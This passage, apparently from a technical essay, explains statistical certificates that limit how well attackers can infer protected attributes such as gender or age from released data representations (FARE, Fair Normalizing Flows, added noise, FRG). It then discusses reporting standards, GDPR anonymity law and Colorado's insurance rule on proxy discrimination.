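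The best attacker guesses, for each cell, the group whose members are more likely to land there. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is

BA* = ½ Σᵢ max(P(cell i | group 0), P(cell i | group 1))

The same quantity limits unfairness. For any classifier built on the cells, the difference between the groups' shares of positive decisions is at most 2·BA* − 1. Jovanović and colleagues compute an upper limit on BA* in stages:

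1. They use the training data to estimate each group's share of the population, and take the least favourable values within the confidence limits.
2. On validation data that played no part in building the tree, they count each group's members in every cell. From these counts they compute an upper limit tᵢ on the best attacker's weighted accuracy in cell i. They divide the permitted error probability among the k cells so that all the limits hold together.
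3. They average tᵢ over a further set of n test cases, which weights each cell by how common it is. They then add (b − a)√(ln(1/ε)/(2n)) for sampling error, where a and b are the smallest and largest tᵢ and ε is the error probability allowed for this step. The result is S*.
4. The certificate is T* = 2S* − 1. With 95% confidence, no classifier's gap exceeds T*, and no attacker's balanced accuracy exceeds (1 + T*)/2.

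Suppose half the population are men, and there are 5,000 validation cases, 5,000 test cases and four equally common cells. Men make up 60%, 55%, 45% and 40% of the cases in the four cells. The best attacker's observed balanced accuracy is 57.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 15 points. The certified limit on the gap is about 22 points. With 40 cells and the same pattern of percentages, the gap is still 15 points, but each cell has 125 validation cases and the limit rises to about 44 points. Finer cells preserve more information for the task but make the certificate looser.

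On health-insurance records with age as the attribute, one FARE representation gave 79.3% task accuracy, a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on it, half of them designed to be as unfair as possible, and their gaps all stayed below the limit. The certificate guarantees that no attacker, known or unknown, can guess the age group from the representation with more than 69.6% balanced accuracy, but this allows far more leakage than removal would. On five other tasks, representations with measured gaps of at most 5 points had certified limits between 12 and 57 points.

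The best FARE classifiers on the main tasks were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on the original data. The loss was larger on the five tasks the encoder had not been trained for. On two of those five tasks, an uncertified method was over 5 points more accurate than FARE when both kept the measured gap under 20 points. The representations are also very coarse. One income representation with a gap of 0.5 points had six cells, one of which held everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. These experiments used tables of personal records. A custodian could cluster image or text vectors in the same way, but would release only each vector's cluster number, which is far less useful than the original vector.

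The 95% confidence applies to a single encoder that the custodian fixed before looking at the validation data. A custodian who builds 20 trees and publishes the best certificate must correct for having chosen among 20. To limit conditional leakage, the custodian must also repeat the calculation within each task label, which leaves fewer cases per cell.

### Known densities and added noise

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) keeps continuous vectors but encodes each group with its own invertible network. Because the networks are invertible, anyone who knows the distribution of the original data can calculate how likely each group is to produce a given output. The best attacker picks the likelier group. Its accuracy on balanced groups is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the statistical distance between the groups' output distributions, and training makes Δ small.

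They illustrate this with two groups, one centred at (−3, 3) and (3, 3) and the other at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task is to tell whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Multiplying the second group's vectors by −1 makes the groups identical, and the sign of the first coordinate still gives the task label. Yet adversarial training rarely found an encoder as good as this one in 100 attempts.

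In practice, custodians have to estimate the original distributions, so the guarantee holds only for the estimates. Balunović and colleagues report that the calculated limits also held against attackers on their real tabular data. Jovanović and colleagues object that reliable density estimates require restrictive smoothness assumptions. The problem would be worse for vectors with 768 coordinates. The encoder also needs each person's group to choose the right network, so a poor density estimate could cause it to add information about the attribute, as QLEACE does.

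Gitiaux and Rangwala's remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every coordinate. The noise blurs nearby vectors together, so a finite sample can represent the distribution. If r is the length of the longest vector divided by the noise's standard deviation, the average error in estimating the best attacker's gap is at most

2e^(r²/2)(1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. With 10,000 cases in each, this is 7 points for r = 1 and 30 points for r = 2, and it exceeds 100 points for r = 3. The noise doesn't remove the attribute by itself. It makes the estimate of what remains more trustworthy, while a separate training objective does the removing. Jovanović and colleagues also point out that a limit on the average over possible samples gives no assurance about the particular sample a custodian has.

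Adding very heavy noise gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a sample. Since no two vectors are more than 2r standard deviations of the noise apart, no attacker's balanced accuracy can exceed Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = 0.1, the limit is 54% for any current or future data. But the same limit applies to every two-valued task label, so the vectors would be almost useless.

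### A certificate with a chosen threshold

FARE's users learn their limit only after fitting the encoder. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level before training. Its method, FRG, trains an encoder on one part of the data, trains an attacker on the encoder's output, and computes an upper confidence limit for that attacker's gap on data held back from both. If the limit exceeds the gap the user chose, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't try another encoder on the same held-back data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

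Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, and it met thresholds as low as 4 points on census income data. They report that it kept the gap within the threshold at least 90% of the time, as intended, and found a solution at least 90% of the time. They also report that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than their desired thresholds. But each setting had only 20 trials, and even if all 20 succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 14%.

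FRG's limits are tighter because it makes a stronger assumption, that a trained neural network can stand in for the best possible attacker its theorem requires. FRG is therefore an equivalence test against one attacker. It gives better evidence than a probe at chance because it accounts for sampling error and uses fresh data. But attackers with a different design have repeatedly recovered attributes that a first attacker missed, and FRG's guarantee doesn't cover them. Luo and colleagues considered limits that don't need FRG's assumption and found them too loose to be practical.

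### When future data differ

FARE, FRG and the noise method all assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. The limit in a FARE certificate depends on how each group is spread over the cells, so a change in that spread invalidates the certificate, but a change in the proportion of men and women doesn't by itself. If 10% of each group's future cases come from an unrelated source, a certified limit of 39.1 points could rise to 45.2, and if all the cases do, the certificate guarantees nothing. A hospital that certifies its vectors on local patients would have to repeat the certification for a partner hospital with different scanners or a different mix of diseases.

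### What a credible report contains

Most custodians won't be able to certify their vectors against every attacker, so they have to report tests in a way that lets others judge them.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Named attacker family, with its training data and computing budget | A score at chance covers only the attackers tested. |
| Fresh attackers, trained after erasure on separate people | The eraser may have adapted to its own adversary, and attackers may recognise individuals. |
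| Several kinds of nonlinear attacker, each with its own score | Linear erasers remove exactly what linear probes detect. |
| Results within each task label | An overall score can hide a leak among people with the same label. |
| The ceiling from the task label alone | Readers need it to separate imputation from conditional leakage. |
| Tests on data from other places or periods | Guarantees and scores apply to the sampled population. |
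| Task accuracy before and after, for linear and nonlinear users | Random vectors would pass every test of leakage. |
| Confidence limits and a margin fixed in advance | Readers can see how large a leak the test could have missed. |

He et al. show why a report should give every attacker's score. Their main attack used either logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The rarest group had only one to nine validation images per fold, so they had to choose by performance over all patients, which sometimes favoured logistic regression. After LEACE, this combined attack scored 0.648 within diagnosis groups on BiomedCLIP vectors, while the neural network alone scored 0.731. Reporting only the combined score would have understated the leak.

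Measuring leakage within labels also requires enough cases for each label. He et al. computed the score only when each diagnosis group in a test fold contained at least 20 images with a tube and 20 without. They recommend reporting the AUROC for each label as well as the average, because a leak in a small group barely changes the average.

The ceiling can change how bad a result looks. After one of Simai and colleagues' edits to a language model's vectors, new probes still predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 77.1% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. But the prompt's topic alone, sorted into 20 clusters, predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an edit that preserved the topic could not have brought the probes down to 50%. A score below the ceiling doesn't show that the vectors are free of the attribute either, as in the case of the X-ray audit that wrongly passed.

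An auditor who tests on shifted data should retrain the attacker on that data. Barrett and colleagues did not do this when they tested on blogs and hotel reviews.

### The European test of anonymity

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person it concerns by any means reasonably likely to be used, considering cost, time and available technology. The law therefore doesn't require protection against every conceivable classifier, and tests with realistic attackers are relevant evidence of whether information is anonymous. The recital also takes technological developments into account, so a test result that is adequate now may not remain adequate.

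However, Recital 26 concerns identity, and erasers target attributes. A vector that is independent of gender can still identify one patient among thousands. Conversely, *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), a study of models of electrical brain recordings, proves that limits on identifying people, or on telling who was in the training data, do not limit attribute inference.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the anonymity test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The board expects regulators to judge this case by case from the developer's documentation, including tests of resistance to attribute inference and other attacks. It gives no number for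 "insignificant", but the word implies an upper limit, so an equivalence test fits it better than a null result does. Somebody still has to choose the equivalence margin and which attackers to test against.

Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people who wrote the comments, even though the sender still has the key to the codes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

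On this reasoning, the same cleaned X-ray vectors could be personal data for the hospital that made them and anonymous for a company that can't link them to patients. He and colleagues, for example, describe an attacker that is a hospital able to look up its own patients. Whether the vectors are personal data therefore depends on the recipient's other records as well as on the vectors, so a probe's accuracy can't settle the question.

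In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data cover personal data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name. Because proxies like this can remain in personal data, a custodian can't assume that deleting the sensitive field, or removing a direction from the vectors, takes the remaining data outside those rules.

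### Colorado's rule on proxy discrimination

Colorado's insurance law focuses on outcomes instead. A 2021 statute restricts how insurers use outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, and models built on that data. The use is unfairly discriminatory if the data or models are correlated with race, sex or another protected characteristic, the outcome is disproportionately negative for that group, and this negative outcome exceeds what the data's or models' link to insurance losses and costs can reasonably explain. Correlation alone isn't enough, so the statute doesn't require insurers to remove every proxy. Like the narrow view of leakage, it allows for information needed for the legitimate task. A regulation that took effect for life insurers in November 2023 requires them to document how they test for discrimination.

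A draft rule that the state's insurance division published in September 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates after adjusting for a short list of factors such as age and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points, and the difference is statistically significant, the insurer would have to investigate which data contribute to the gap. The draft applies a similar test to premiums.

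Statistics can answer this question fairly well because the insurer has a fixed set of decisions and doesn't need to anticipate unknown attackers. But if only statistically significant gaps count, a gap is less likely to be detected when the sample is small. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants, with 200 in each group. An unadjusted comparison would find a significant difference only about 22% of the time. Errors in estimated race also make gaps look smaller. If a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, and these errors are unrelated to approval, a true gap of 5 points will appear to be 3 points. An equivalence test would solve the first problem by making the insurer show that the gap is below 5 points, but many small insurers would then fail for lack of data.

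A certificate on the representation could in principle protect an insurer before it makes any decisions, since FARE's T* limits the approval gap of every model built on the cells. But the lowest limit Jovanović and colleagues published for their transfer tests is 12 points, more than twice Colorado's draft threshold. For now, an insurer would learn more from testing its decisions directly.
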